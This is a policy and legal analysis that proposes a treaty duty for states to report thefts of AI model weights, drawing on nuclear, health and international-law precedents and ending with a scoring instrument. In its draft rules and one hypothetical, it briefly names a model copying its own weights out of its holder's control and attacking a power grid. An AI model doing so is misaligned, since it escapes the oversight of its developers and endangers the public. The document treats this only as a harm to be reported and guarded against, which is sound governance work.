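Nuclear material is scarce. Physics Today reports that most seizures of potentially weapons-usable material involved grams, and that the last seizure of kilograms was in 1994. A bomb takes kilograms, so someone who steals a few grams must find more, and each attempt gives the police another chance to catch them. A thief who copies a complete set of weights already has the whole model, and can easily make a thousand more copies.

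Nuclear material can also be measured, so the operator of a store can weigh the stock and compare it with the records. A stock check finds nothing missing after model weights are copied, so investigators have to work from logs, which may be missing or altered. Article 5(2)(a) covers thefts and credible threats of theft but has no category for a theft that may already have happened, which will be one of the most common situations with model weights.

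Finally, police can recover nuclear material, and Article 5(2) is largely about helping them do so, including by checking the shipping container and returning what was stolen. The difference from weights is smaller in practice, because much of the stolen material is not recovered. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reports that almost 55 per cent of the 730 thefts and attempted thefts in the database occurred during transport, and that in more than 59 per cent of those cases, or roughly 240, the material is still missing. Notices about such thefts already warn people as well as help find the material. With weights, warning is the main purpose, so the duty has to include notifying the states that use the model as well as those that might catch the thief.

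Plutonium remains dangerous for thousands of years, while a stolen model gives whoever holds it much less advantage once anyone can download an equally capable one. A duty to notify could sensibly end at that point.

### A redrafted rule

The version below keeps the structure of Article 5(2)(a) but replaces the phrases that give the notifying state the most discretion. "Covered weights" and the time limit would need their own articles.

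> 1. A State Party shall inform every State that it has reason to believe a weight breach could harm, and every State that could help limit the harm, when it has reasonable grounds to believe that:
>
> (a) a usable copy of covered weights has left the control of its authorised holder;
>
> (b) someone without authority, or the model itself, has had access to covered weights, and the evidence does not rule out copying; or
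>
> (c) a particular person or group plans to take or publish covered weights and has the means to do so, and the holder cannot promptly remove those means.
>
> 2. This duty applies to weights that belong to a company under the State's jurisdiction and to weights on computers in its territory.
>
> 3. The State shall not delay notice because it does not know who is responsible, why they acted or whether harm will follow.
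>
> 4. A State Party that learns of such an event or plan in another State shall inform that State.
>
> 5. Military or intelligence use of the weights does not end the duty, unless a government or its contractor developed them from scratch solely for that use. The State may leave details of such use out of the notice.

"Has reason to believe" replaces "appear to it", so that a state left out of a notice can point to facts that the notifying state had and ignored. Under paragraph 2, the United States and Norway may both send notices when an American company's weights disappear from a Norwegian data centre. Duplicate notices are a small nuisance compared with neither government sending one because each assumes the other has.

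#### A confirmed theft

Suppose logs show that an intruder copied a company's best model to a rented server abroad. Article 5(2)(a), applied to weights, would probably cover this, although a lawyer might argue that copying a file without removing it is not "taking" it. The government could comply by telling two allies some weeks later.

Paragraph 1(a) of the redraft plainly applies. The government would have to inform the countries whose banks and hospitals rely on the model. It would also have to inform the country where the server is, where police might seize the server before the thief moves the file. For a popular model, the government could have to inform most of the world's countries.

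It could also include the government that ordered the theft, which would learn from the notice that investigators had discovered it. An exception for a suspected government would be reasonable if it applied to that government alone. Otherwise, a state could use its suspicion of one country as an excuse to tell nobody.

#### An intrusion in which copying cannot be excluded

In the second case, an intruder spends nine days inside a company's network with a password that gives access to the stored model weights. The company has complete logs for only four of those days. It shuts the intruder out and finds no sign that the intruder copied the weights.

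A government applying the nuclear wording could in good faith stay silent, because it has not confirmed a theft and could say that the threat has passed now that the intruder is gone. Paragraph 1(b) of the redraft requires the government to send a notice, in which it would state that the evidence is incomplete.

Companies can rarely prove that nothing was copied, so governments could receive too many notices. The redraft limits the number by requiring that someone gained access to the weights themselves. Hacktron's break-in at OpenAI would not count on that basis unless the researchers had reached the weights. The rule would also give companies a reason to keep good logs, since a company with full records could often rule out copying and avoid having to send a notice.

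The greater danger is that officials too easily accept an early reassurance like the one Fireworks AI gave. A government should therefore have to record what evidence ruled out copying, and reopen the question if that evidence changes.

#### An insider's threat to publish

Suppose an engineer with legitimate access to the weights threatens to publish them on Friday unless the company stops training a new model. The nuclear text covers this fairly well, since "credible threat" fits and Article 7 of the CPPNM separately makes it a crime to threaten theft of nuclear material to coerce someone. But the engineer already has lawful access, so publishing the weights may not count as a theft or "taking".

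Paragraph 1(c) expressly covers publication, but allows the company a short time to deal with the danger itself. If the company cancels the engineer's access within the hour and can show that no copy left the building, no notice is due. This is better than warning dozens of governments at once, because news of a private dispute might leak and prompt others to look for the file.

If the engineer may already have a copy at home, the case falls under paragraph 1(b), and cancelling the account no longer helps. Other governments would then need the notice before Friday, so that hosting platforms could prepare to block the file.

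The rule must not cover an employee who threatens only to reveal safety problems. That employee may be a government's best source of information, and a disclosure that does not involve taking or releasing the weights is not a weight breach.

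## Making the duty depend on effects abroad: the nuclear accident rule

Under the CPPNM, theft alone triggers the duty to inform, whereas the Early Notification Convention applies only when an accident could affect safety in another state. A similar condition for model weights would spare governments from reporting breaches that endanger nobody abroad. But the nuclear wording is designed for a hazard that must cross a border to do harm abroad, and someone can use a stolen model to harm people abroad without moving it out of the country.

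### From Chernobyl to a treaty in five months

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government did not warn other states. Two days later, radiation monitors at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant sounded an alarm as employees were leaving. The Swedish authorities learned of the readings at about 10 a.m., according to *Chernobyl its impact on Sweden* (National Institute of Radiation Protection, 1986).

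Time reported that Soviet officials denied for six hours that anything had happened, until a television newsreader read a four-sentence statement at 9 p.m. UPI (1986) quoted the version from TASS, the Soviet news agency, which admitted that an accident had damaged a reactor and said that those affected were receiving aid. The statement did not mention radiation, so it could not help a foreign government decide whether to restrict milk or keep children indoors.

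Experts from 62 countries met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August and agreed on a text by consensus (IAEA, *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection*, 1986). The IAEA's members adopted it on 26 September, five months after the accident (Flakus and Johnson, *Binding Agreements for Nuclear Safety*, 1998). The convention entered into force a month later and now has 136 parties, including four international organisations (Nuclear Energy Agency, *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*).

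The experts started from guidelines on reporting releases that cross borders, which the IAEA had already written by 1984. Governments that want a treaty on weights could also prepare a text in advance, since a serious theft might hold politicians' attention for only a few months.

### The conditions in Article 1

A state must give notice only when an accident meets every condition in Article 1, which the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) reproduces.

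- **A listed facility or activity.** The list includes any nuclear reactor "wherever located", fuel and waste facilities, the transport and storage of fuel and waste, and various uses of radioactive isotopes. The facility or activity must belong to the state, or to a person or company under its jurisdiction or control.
- **A release.** Radioactive material has escaped or is likely to escape.
- **A crossing.** The accident "has resulted or may result in an international transboundary release".
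- **Significance abroad.** That release "could be of radiological safety significance for another State".

The state must then "forthwith" notify the IAEA and the states that "are or may be physically affected" and promptly send them the technical details listed in Article 5.

The words "likely", "may" and "could" set a low threshold, so a government cannot wait until instruments abroad detect the radiation. But the treaty does not define radiological safety significance, and in practice the state that had the accident decides whether the accident meets the conditions. Another state can take a dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice only if neither side has opted out of that procedure. The declarations in the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* show that the United States, the Soviet Union, China and France all opted out when they signed.

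Italy objected to leaving so much to that state's judgement. Its expert at the Vienna talks proposed that states report any accident with a significant release, even if the effects stayed within their borders. He also argued that the duty should last until it became clear that the accident would not affect other states, since the aim was early warning.

The second argument is more useful for weights. Requiring governments to report every breach, however local, would produce many pointless notices. If the duty instead applies until the evidence rules out harm abroad, the government that can investigate bears the burden of uncertainty.

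The Swedish expert expected neighbouring states to agree on exact trigger levels among themselves. That makes sense for radiation, which is usually strongest near the accident. But distance does not protect a state from a stolen model, so agreements between neighbours would do little to settle when other states should be told.

### Weapons accidents and voluntary notice

Article 1's list leaves out nuclear weapons and weapons tests. This exclusion is narrower than the CPPNM's military exclusion, because the list covers reactors used for military purposes. As worded, the treaty applies to a submarine's reactor but not to a warhead.

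Until the day before the experts finished, the American delegate had instructions to oppose any mention of weapons, even an implicit one. The compromise was Article 3, under which states "may notify" other nuclear accidents in order to minimise the radiological consequences. The American delegate promised that the United States would voluntarily report all accidents that had or might have effects across a border. The Soviet, British and Chinese experts made similar statements, and the Resident Representative of China to the IAEA (1986) confirmed China's promise in writing that November.

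France said it would have preferred a treaty covering all nuclear accidents. But its expert claimed that states implicitly kept the right to withhold information that might endanger national security, which could defeat much of the purpose of a wider treaty.

When India ratified the treaty in 1988, it complained of "serious and inherent defects" because the treaty did not oblige nuclear-weapon states to report weapons accidents. It joined anyway, relying on assurances from all five of those states, according to the declarations in the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1997). Egypt also declared that it read the treaty in light of those assurances. The two countries' statements make the assurances politically harder to abandon, though Article 3 still provides only that states "may" report such accidents.

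There is little evidence of how well the promises work. In 1996 a British defence minister told Parliament that no accident with a British nuclear weapon had ever required the government to inform another state (Hansard 1996). He said Britain also had bilateral arrangements, whose terms were classified.

Similar promises could partly fill the gap left by excluding models that governments build solely for military or intelligence use. When joining, a state that claims this exclusion could declare which losses it would still report, such as the theft of a model able to disable hospitals or power grids. The promise would be weaker than its nuclear equivalent because the government would have more to gain by hiding a loss. Foreign instruments might well detect radiation from a weapons accident, but nobody abroad is likely to detect the theft of a secret model until someone uses it.

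### Applying the conditions to model weights

A list of facilities would work badly for weights because it might include a developer's data centres but miss a contractor's server or an engineer's laptop. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, rejected a list of activities when it drafted rules on preventing cross-border harm. Its *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) explain that new technology would quickly make a list out of date, and that the risk mostly depends on how, and in what setting, people carry out an activity. The phrase "wherever located" is still worth keeping, because a rule could cover the weights themselves wherever anyone holds them.

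A rule for model weights would have to drop the word "accident", because theft is deliberate. "Release" is easier to adapt, and would mean that a usable copy has left the control of its authorised holder. The condition that the release may cross a border is harder to adapt, as three cases show.

#### A copy on a foreign server

Suppose a thief copies the weights from a company in California to a rented server in Singapore. A copy has crossed a border, and the company's logs may show when. The theft meets the condition, but the condition is little help in deciding whom to warn. Singapore can seize the server, but the thief may be in a third country and planning to attack a fourth.

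#### A file posted online

If an employee posts the weights on an American website hosted on an American server, nothing has left the country yet, but people abroad can start downloading the file within minutes. The words "may result" would require the United States to give notice at once, without proof that anyone abroad had a copy.

#### A thief who stays at home

In the third case, the thief keeps the weights on a drive in California. The US government could argue that nothing has crossed a border and, if police are watching the thief, that nothing is likely to. Yet the thief could run the model on computers in California and use it to attack a hospital in Spain without sending the weights abroad.

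Radioactive material in California cannot hurt anyone in Spain unless it gets there, so the nuclear rule can safely ignore a release that does not cross a border. A rule on stolen weights cannot make the same exception, because the danger to other countries depends more on the thief's plans and the model's abilities than on where the weights are stored.

#### Is a state "physically affected"?

Article 2 requires notice to states that "are or may be physically affected". On an ordinary reading, a thief's possession of model weights does not physically affect Spain, even if Spain may face an attack later. A lawyer could reply that "may be" covers future effects, and that an attack that shuts down hospital equipment has physical effects.

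That reply is reasonable but not safe enough for a treaty, and a rule on weights should leave out the word "physically". Unlike a radioactive cloud that has crossed a border, a stolen model usually does damage only if somebody chooses to use it. A government that wanted to stay silent could say that nobody had yet done so. Some serious harms, such as the theft of medical records, may also have no physical effect.

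### Location or foreseeable harm

A drafter can make the duty depend on where the copy is or may go, or on whether harm abroad is foreseeable. The two tests lead to the same result in obvious cases but to different results in others.

| Event | Location test | Foreseeable harm test |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a frontier model to a foreign server | Notify | Notify |
| An employee posts a frontier model online | Notify | Notify |
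| A thief at home uses the model against foreign hospitals | No notice if the copy is unlikely to leave | Notify |
| A thief takes an encrypted copy abroad but cannot get the key | Notify | No notice |
| A thief takes an old model, weaker than free ones, abroad | Notify | No notice |

The location test is easier to apply because a server address or a log entry can settle whether it is met. A test of foreseeable harm requires a prediction, and an embarrassed government may predict that no harm will follow. But the location test gives the wrong answer when silence could lead to deaths, and investigators often do not know where a copy has gone. Foreseeable harm is the better trigger, provided that the notifying state is not the only judge of what was foreseeable.

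The June 2001 draft of the International Law Commission's commentary offers a way to limit that discretion. It judges risk by the view of possible harm that "a properly informed observer had or ought to have had" (International Law Commission, 2001). A government that underestimated the danger would still have the duty, but nobody could blame it for harm that no informed person could have expected.

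The Commission's definition also combines the probability of harm with its size, covering both a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm. "Significant" harm must be more than detectable but need not be serious or substantial. For model weights, a small chance that a thief could use the model to start an epidemic would count, as would a high chance of large-scale bank fraud, but a small chance of minor fraud would not.

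### The duty to warn in the Corfu Channel case

General international law requires states to give some warnings even without a treaty. The leading case is the International Court of Justice's *Judgment of 9 April 1949* (1949), in a dispute between Britain and Albania. On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel. By Britain's count, 44 people died and 42 were injured.

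The Court could not establish who had laid the mines, and found insufficient evidence that Albania had colluded with Yugoslavia. But it concluded that nobody could have laid them without Albania's knowledge, because Albania watched the channel closely and tests showed that its lookouts would have seen the work. Albania should therefore have notified shipping in general and warned the approaching British ships.

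The Court based this duty on basic humanity, freedom of navigation, and the principle that a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate other states' rights. Freedom of navigation has no bearing on stolen weights, but the other two principles might apply.

The judgment is most useful when the thief stays in the country where the model was stolen. If the US government knew that someone in California was about to use a stolen model against Spanish hospitals, there would be a strong argument that it had to warn Spain. Not knowing the thief's name would not excuse it, just as Albania's duty did not depend on knowing who laid the mines.

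The Court accepted that if the mines had been laid only the night before, a general notice to all shipping might have been impossible. Albania could still have warned the ships near the danger, since its lookouts had reported them at about 1 p.m. A government with many states to inform should likewise call the likely target first and send the general notice afterwards.

The argument from Corfu Channel weakens once the copy has moved abroad. The company's home state is then a victim of the theft, and the thief no longer needs that state's territory to attack anyone. The principle applies instead to the state that hosts the copy, if that state knows about it. But the host state may not know, while the company's government has all the evidence. A treaty therefore has to place a duty on the company's government expressly, because Corfu Channel may not impose one.

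The judgment is also of little use against a government that does not know about a breach. The Court refused to presume that a state knows of every unlawful act on its territory, and held that control of the territory does not shift the burden of proof. But it let the victim state rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, and held that a state asked for an explanation cannot simply plead ignorance. Albania lost largely because it had lookouts, whereas a government that does not require companies to report breaches has no comparable source of information and could truthfully say that it was never told.

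Another reason for caution is that Albania's lawyer accepted that his country would be responsible if it had known of the mines in time to warn ships. The Court therefore did not have to defend a duty to warn against a state that denied it, or explain how far that duty extends beyond mines and ships.

### The 2001 articles and the limit to physical harm

The Commission's 2001 articles seem closer to what a weight breach requires. They cover lawful activities that carry a risk of significant harm abroad. Article 17 ("Notification of an emergency") in the Centre for International Law's *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) requires a state to notify, without delay, other states likely to be affected. Training and storing a powerful model is lawful, and the theft of its weights could be the emergency that makes it dangerous.

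The commentary is also stricter about ignorance than the Court was. It extends the duty of prevention to identifying risky activities on a continuing basis. On this view, a government that never asked its AI companies about security could not use its ignorance as an excuse.

The main objection is that the articles apply only to harm caused through an activity's "physical consequences". Under the Commission's draft commentary, those consequences must result from the activity's physical quality, without an intervening policy decision. In the commentary's example, the articles cover the risk that a weapons stockpile explodes by accident, but they do not treat using the weapons in war as a consequence of storing them.

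Stolen weights usually fall on the wrong side of that line, because the harm depends on a thief deciding to use them. A model that copied itself and attacked a power grid would be closer to the accidental explosion, since no person would have chosen the attack. Even then, a state could argue that software is not physical in the sense the Commission meant.

The objection is based on a correct reading of the articles, but the Commission's reason for the limit does not apply to weights. The Commission wanted to exclude harm from monetary, social and economic policies, such as a change in interest rates. A treaty on weights can exclude such harm by listing the kinds of harm it covers.

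The articles are also not a treaty. Pemmaraju (2023), who led the Commission's work on the subject, notes in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* that the UN General Assembly only "took note" of them. Together with Corfu Channel, the articles give a drafter good arguments that a duty to warn would not be radical, but they don't provide a rule that a foreign ministry could confidently rely on immediately after a theft.

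### A redrafted effects rule

The redrafted CPPNM duty requires notice to every state that a weight breach "could harm". The text below defines "could harm" using the Commission's test of risk and Italy's argument about uncertainty.

> 1. A weight breach could harm a State if a properly informed observer would foresee a risk of significant harm there. This includes either a high probability of significant harm or a low probability of disastrous harm.
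>
> 2. The risk may exist wherever the copy is, and even if harm would occur only after someone decided to use it.
>
> 3. Harm means death, injury, damage to property or the environment, serious disruption of essential services, or large-scale theft of money or personal data. It does not include sales lost to a competitor.
>
> 4. The notifying State shall presume that a breach could harm other States until the evidence shows otherwise. It shall record that evidence and reconsider its decision if the facts change.
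>
> 5. A State Party may also give notice of any other weight breach.

Paragraph 4 reverses the position under the nuclear treaty. A government would not need to prove that harm was likely before sending a notice, but it would need evidence to justify not sending one. It could reasonably stay silent if the thief could not decrypt the copy. It should not stay silent just because it hopes a criminal group lacks the skill to run the model, since the group could sell the file to someone with that skill.

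Almost any theft of a frontier model could harm almost any country, so under this condition governments would still have to report most breaches to nearly every other state. That is a good reason not to make proof of effects abroad the main trigger. The condition works better as a narrow exception for old models and unusable copies, with the burden of proof on the government that wants to stay silent.

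The last words of paragraph 4 cover dangers that appear later. The Commission's draft commentary gives the example of a safe reservoir that becomes dangerous after an earthquake. Similarly, experts could at first judge a stolen model harmless, and researchers might discover months later that a little extra training makes it good at finding flaws in hospital software. The duty to notify would begin on the day the government learned of the discovery, so officials should keep a list of the breaches they decided not to report.

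## Deciding whether a particular breach must be notified

The redrafted rules require a government to tell other states about a weight breach unless evidence shows that it could not significantly harm them. Officials must decide whether a particular breach meets that test, often within hours and with many facts missing. Health officials face the same problem when an outbreak begins, and they use a fixed set of questions in the IHR, called a decision instrument.

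### Annex 2 of the health regulations

Under the current instrument, Annex 2 in the World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies* (2024), a state must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of even a single case of smallpox, polio caused by a wild virus, SARS, or human influenza caused by a new subtype. Officials do not have to assess how severe the case is first.

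Officials must always apply four questions to diseases on a second list, which includes cholera and yellow fever. They must also apply the questions to any other event of potential international concern, including one with an unknown cause. The 2024 amendments single out clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown or new cause, which is how COVID-19 first appeared.

| Question | Any one of these makes the answer "yes" |
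|---|---|
| Is the public health impact serious? | Many cases or deaths for the time and place; potential for high impact; a need for outside help |
| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | An unknown cause, strange symptoms or an unusual setting; the return of a disease that the country had eliminated |
| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | A link to similar events abroad; anything that could carry the disease over a border |
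| Is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions? | Restrictions after similar events; a suspect product that crosses borders; an international gathering or busy tourist area; enquiries from foreign officials or international media |

The state must notify WHO if it answers "yes" to any two of the four questions. Suppose doctors in a port city find nine patients with severe pneumonia and cannot identify the cause. The unknown cause makes the event unusual, and ships could carry the disease abroad, so the state must notify WHO even though nobody has died.

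The item on enquiries is worth adapting for model weights. Once foreign officials ask about an outbreak, a state already has one "yes", and one more obliges it to notify. In a treaty on weights, an enquiry from another government could oblige the state to apply the instrument and send back its answers, even if it would prefer not to look into the rumour.

### How accurately the questions sort events

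Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues (2012), in *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases*, evaluated the four questions the way doctors evaluate a screening test. They took 175 events from a published list of emerging diseases, working backwards from the most recent. An investigator answered the questions for each event using only information available at the time. Three experts, who did not know the investigator's decisions, then judged with hindsight whether the event had been of international concern.

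| | Of international concern | Not of concern | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice required | 44 | 80 | 124 |
| No notice required | 2 | 49 | 51 |
| Total | 46 | 129 | 175 |

The investigator would have reported 44 of the 46 important events, which gives the instrument a sensitivity of 95.6 per cent. Its specificity, the share of unimportant events that the investigator left out, was only 38 per cent. The paper gives the positive predictive value, the share of notices that concerned an important event, as 35.8 per cent, although 44 out of 124 notices is 35.5 per cent.

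Edelstein and colleagues defend this imbalance on the grounds that missing a serious outbreak is much worse than sending an unnecessary notice. They add that the imbalance would become a problem if states sent many more notices, since somebody has to check each one.

Most of the errors came from the two vaguest questions, whether an event was serious and whether it was unusual. The investigator and the experts agreed on the first in just under half of cases, no better than a coin toss, and on the second in 58 per cent. They agreed in 81 per cent of cases on international spread and 96 per cent on travel and trade restrictions. The last figure may overstate how reliable that question is, because two people who nearly always answer "no" will mostly agree. Even so, the results support the paper's advice to define "serious" and "unusual" more tightly. An instrument for weights should ask about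 things officials can check, such as whether the thief's copy is complete, rather than whether the breach is "serious".

The study's figures have three main limits. The experts judged each event on hindsight versions of the same four criteria, so the study measured how well an official could predict the answers, not whether the questions were the right ones. The investigator also applied the questions to every event, whereas real officials would first set aside obviously minor ones and so send fewer unnecessary notices. Most importantly, the investigator had nothing to lose by answering "yes", while a government that fears for its trade or the reputation of its leading AI company may answer differently.

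### What health officials made of it

In *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations*, Anema, Druyts and colleagues (2012) asked national focal points, the offices that exchange urgent messages with WHO, what they thought of Annex 2. Between October 2009 and February 2010 they interviewed 29 focal points and then surveyed 193, of which 133 replied. Of those who answered, 77 per cent said they always or usually used Annex 2 to assess possible emergencies, and 95 per cent said it was always or usually useful.

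The first figure is probably too high. Edelstein and colleagues quote a finding of "little evidence" that states used Annex 2 frequently or routinely. WHO commissioned the survey, and offices that ignored the instrument may have been less likely to reply. The survey is better evidence of what officials found difficult. Half wanted numerical thresholds for particular diseases, and two thirds wanted more example cases for training. The two lists of diseases can also cause confusion. The review's own introduction wrongly includes cholera and yellow fever among the diseases that a state must always notify.

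Many offices also lacked the information they needed. Nearly all received data from health agencies, but only 17 per cent received any from national security agencies, and 34 per cent had access to data on bioterrorist attacks. An office that handles weight breaches would need a legal right to the company's logs, test results for the stolen model and intelligence about the intruder. Without it, officials would have to guess whether a breach must be notified.

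### Eight criteria for AI incidents

*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a decision tool for all kinds of AI incidents. Officials work through eight criteria in order and escalate the incident for an international response, send an alert, or discard it.

1. Was AI a causal factor?
2. Is the AI system in scope? The proposal excludes no field of use.
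3. Does the incident meet a condition for immediate escalation?
4. Is it part of a wider pattern of incidents?
5. Has it caused harm in a recognised category, at one of the top two levels of a five-level scale?
6. Does containing it, or responding to its spread, require international coordination?
7. Has it caused irreversible harm with consequences in other countries?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness in other systems too?

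Weight exfiltration is one of three conditions for immediate escalation under the third criterion. The others are expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and a developer's loss of control over its AI system. The weight condition applies when the model, without its safeguards, would make serious misuse significantly easier and nobody has confirmed containment. Unlike under SB 53, officials do not have to wait for proof of harm.

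Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, explain that there is little time to intervene and that nobody can see the whole chain of events. A developer may see that somebody copied its model but not see the attack that follows, while the victim sees only the attack. This is a good argument for requiring notice before harm occurs.

The requirement that containment be unconfirmed excludes very few breaches, because officials can almost never be sure that no other copy exists. In practice, whether a breach must be notified would depend on the model's capabilities.

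The order of the criteria creates a more serious problem. If a hacker uses a stolen password to copy a model, AI is stolen but plays no part in causing the theft. Someone who read the first criterion literally would discard the case before reaching the third. Gomez and colleagues clearly did not intend this, but they applied the first criterion strictly elsewhere. They discarded a case in which OpenAI allegedly failed to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting, on the grounds that AI was not in the causal chain.

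Testing a weight theft might have exposed the problem, but none of the ten test cases in either the full-length paper or a shorter version was a weight theft. The cases included espionage using Anthropic's Claude Code, sexualised deepfakes made with xAI's Grok, and Russian disinformation campaigns. Five were escalated, two led to alerts and three were discarded. One of the discarded cases involved military targeting systems, although the second criterion is not supposed to exclude any field.

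The case closest to a weight breach was an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. Security researchers got into it in under three minutes and found about 1.5 million access tokens. The case led only to an alert because the researchers reported the flaw before it caused much harm. The tests therefore give some evidence about the other criteria but almost none about the condition on weights.

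The proposal's fourth criterion is also useful for weight breaches. It groups incidents with a shared cause, so that several small ones can count as a large one. This matters because a thief could steal a whole model by taking a third of it on each of three visits. Gomez and colleagues suggest a window of about 30 days for incidents with the same technical cause, but a year would be safer because a thief could spread the visits over several months.

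The proposal also requires officials to use the worst estimate of irreversible harm that the first evidence allows, and to revise it later. This suits stolen weights well, because other states cannot recover the weeks they lose without a warning, and a government can withdraw a warning that proves unnecessary.

### An instrument for weight breaches

Like Annex 2, the instrument below starts with a list of events that must always be notified, but it replaces the rule that any two "yes" answers are enough to require notification. That rule would work badly for weights because a single fact can remove the danger. For example, if nobody can decrypt the stolen file, the model's capabilities and who has the file don't matter.

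A government would always have to notify other states when:

- a usable copy of a listed model has left the control of its authorised holder, or someone without authority has had access to the weights and the evidence does not rule out copying;
- any model has copied its own weights to a computer outside its authorised holder's control; or
- someone has used stolen or leaked weights to cause or attempt serious harm.

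A listed model is one that official tests show to be more useful than any openly published model for a major cyberattack or a mass-casualty weapon. Each government would keep a confidential list of such models on its territory, including unreleased ones. Officials would score a breach of any other model on five questions.

| Question | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability:** who could the model help to cause serious harm, with its safeguards removed? | Nobody, to any significant degree | Experts only | People without expertise |
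| **Completeness:** could the holder run the copy? | No, for example because it is encrypted and the key is safe | Only after a skilled team rebuilt missing parts | Yes |
| **Safeguards:** how hard would it be to remove those in the weights? | Months of work for a skilled team | Days or weeks of further training | There are none |
| **Holder:** who probably has the copy? | Police have the thief and every device known to have held it | A known person who could neither run it nor sell it | Anyone else |
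| **Open models:** does a freely available model match it? | In every dangerous ability, and the stolen model is out of service | Only in some abilities, or the stolen model is still in service | In none |

An unknown answer scores 2. No notice is due if the score for capability, completeness or open models is 0. Otherwise, the government must send a notice if the total is 5 or more. Officials would score losses with the same cause or thief together, and record every breach they did not report. These examples show how the scoring would work for models that are not listed.

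| Breach | Capability | Completeness | Safeguards | Holder | Open models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted copy of a strong model, key safe | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | No notice |
| Retired model that free models fully match | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | No notice |
| Partial copy of a mid-range model, thief arrested and drive seized | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4: no notice |
| The same partial copy, thief unknown | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6: notify |
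| Small model for designing viruses, thief unknown | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10: notify |

The last example is one that a threshold based on training computation could miss.

Officials can answer three of the questions before any breach occurs. A model's capabilities, its safeguards and the best open alternative do not depend on who steals it, so the government could keep those scores on file and update them regularly. During an emergency, investigators would only have to find out how much the thief took and who probably has it.

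The question about the holder needs the most care. It concerns the holder's means rather than motive. Gomez and colleagues left intent out of their criteria because officials can rarely establish it early, and they note that the IHR apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. An unknown holder scores 2, so a lack of information can never lower the total. Officials would not have to include their answer in the notice.

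The cut-off of 5 is a starting point that has not yet been tested. Governments could test it as Edelstein and colleagues tested Annex 2. Officials from several countries would score a set of real and invented breaches using only the early facts, and a separate panel would then judge the same breaches using all the facts. If officials scored the same breach very differently, the wording would need to be revised before anyone relied on it.

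### When an equally capable model is free to download

A theft adds little danger if the thief could have downloaded something just as good. This is a sound reason not to notify, and it will often apply, because the best open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the open models had been four months behind on average in general capability since January.

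The gap between open-weight and closed models depends on the ability and the test. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, performed about as well on 70 narrow hacking tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* used a different measure and put the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months. A government that wanted to avoid sending a notice could choose the test with the smaller gap, so states should agree on the tests in advance.

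In biology the gap may be smaller still. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model when OpenAI tested it in August 2025 on practical knowledge and troubleshooting related to biological risks. A stolen model could therefore add almost nothing to the danger from biological weapons but still give hackers an advantage of several months. For this reason, the instrument's score falls to 0 only if an open model matches the stolen one in every dangerous ability.

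Officials should compare the stolen model with an open one after removing the safeguards from both. An open model whose developer filtered dangerous material out of the training data may match the stolen one on ordinary tests but be much less useful to a criminal.

Equal ability is not enough if the company still supplies the stolen model to customers, because the thief can search the weights for flaws to use against those customers. The last question therefore also requires the stolen model to be out of service.

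*Who Does Withholding Delay? (2026)*, an economic analysis of decisions to hold back weights, distinguishes three periods: the time between two models' releases, the time a particular group needs to switch from one to the other, and the time it needs to carry out an attack. A gang that has spent months building tools around a stolen model may not switch to an open one as soon as it appears. An old theft can therefore remain dangerous for a while after an open model catches up, so officials should check for signs that the thief is still using the copy.

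Government testers can make these comparisons quickly. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 when its developer had released it but not yet published the weights. They found it significantly weaker at hacking than the newest frontier models. With such results on file, officials could tell on the day of a theft whether a published model was truly equivalent to the stolen one.

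### False alarms and missed cases

Any instrument will misclassify some breaches, and the number of false alarms depends heavily on how rare serious breaches are. Suppose governments assess 20 breaches a year, 2 of which matter to other states, using an instrument as accurate as Annex 2 was in the study.

- Of the 2 that matter, they would report 2 × 0.956, or about 1.9.
- Of the 18 that do not, they would report 18 × 0.62, or about 11.2.

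They would send about 13 notices a year, of which about 15 per cent would matter. The share was 36 per cent in the study because more than a quarter of its events were important, compared with a tenth here. In general, if *p* is the share of breaches that matter, the share of notices that matter is:

(sensitivity × *p*) ÷ (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

The table compares this case with two others. In one, governments use a stricter instrument with a sensitivity and specificity of 80 per cent. In the other, they keep the study's rates but assess ten times as many breaches, of which the same 2 matter. The breach numbers and the stricter instrument's rates are invented for illustration.

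| | 20 breaches, study's rates | 20 breaches, stricter instrument | 200 breaches, study's rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices a year | 13 | 5 | 125 |
| Share of notices that matter | 15% | 31% | 1.5% |
| Serious breaches missed in ten years | About 1 | 4 | About 1 |

The stricter instrument would avoid about 76 false alarms over ten years but miss about three additional serious breaches. It would be the better choice only if missing a serious breach did less harm than about 24 unnecessary notices. That seems unlikely when a breach could involve a model that helps people make biological weapons or shut down hospitals.

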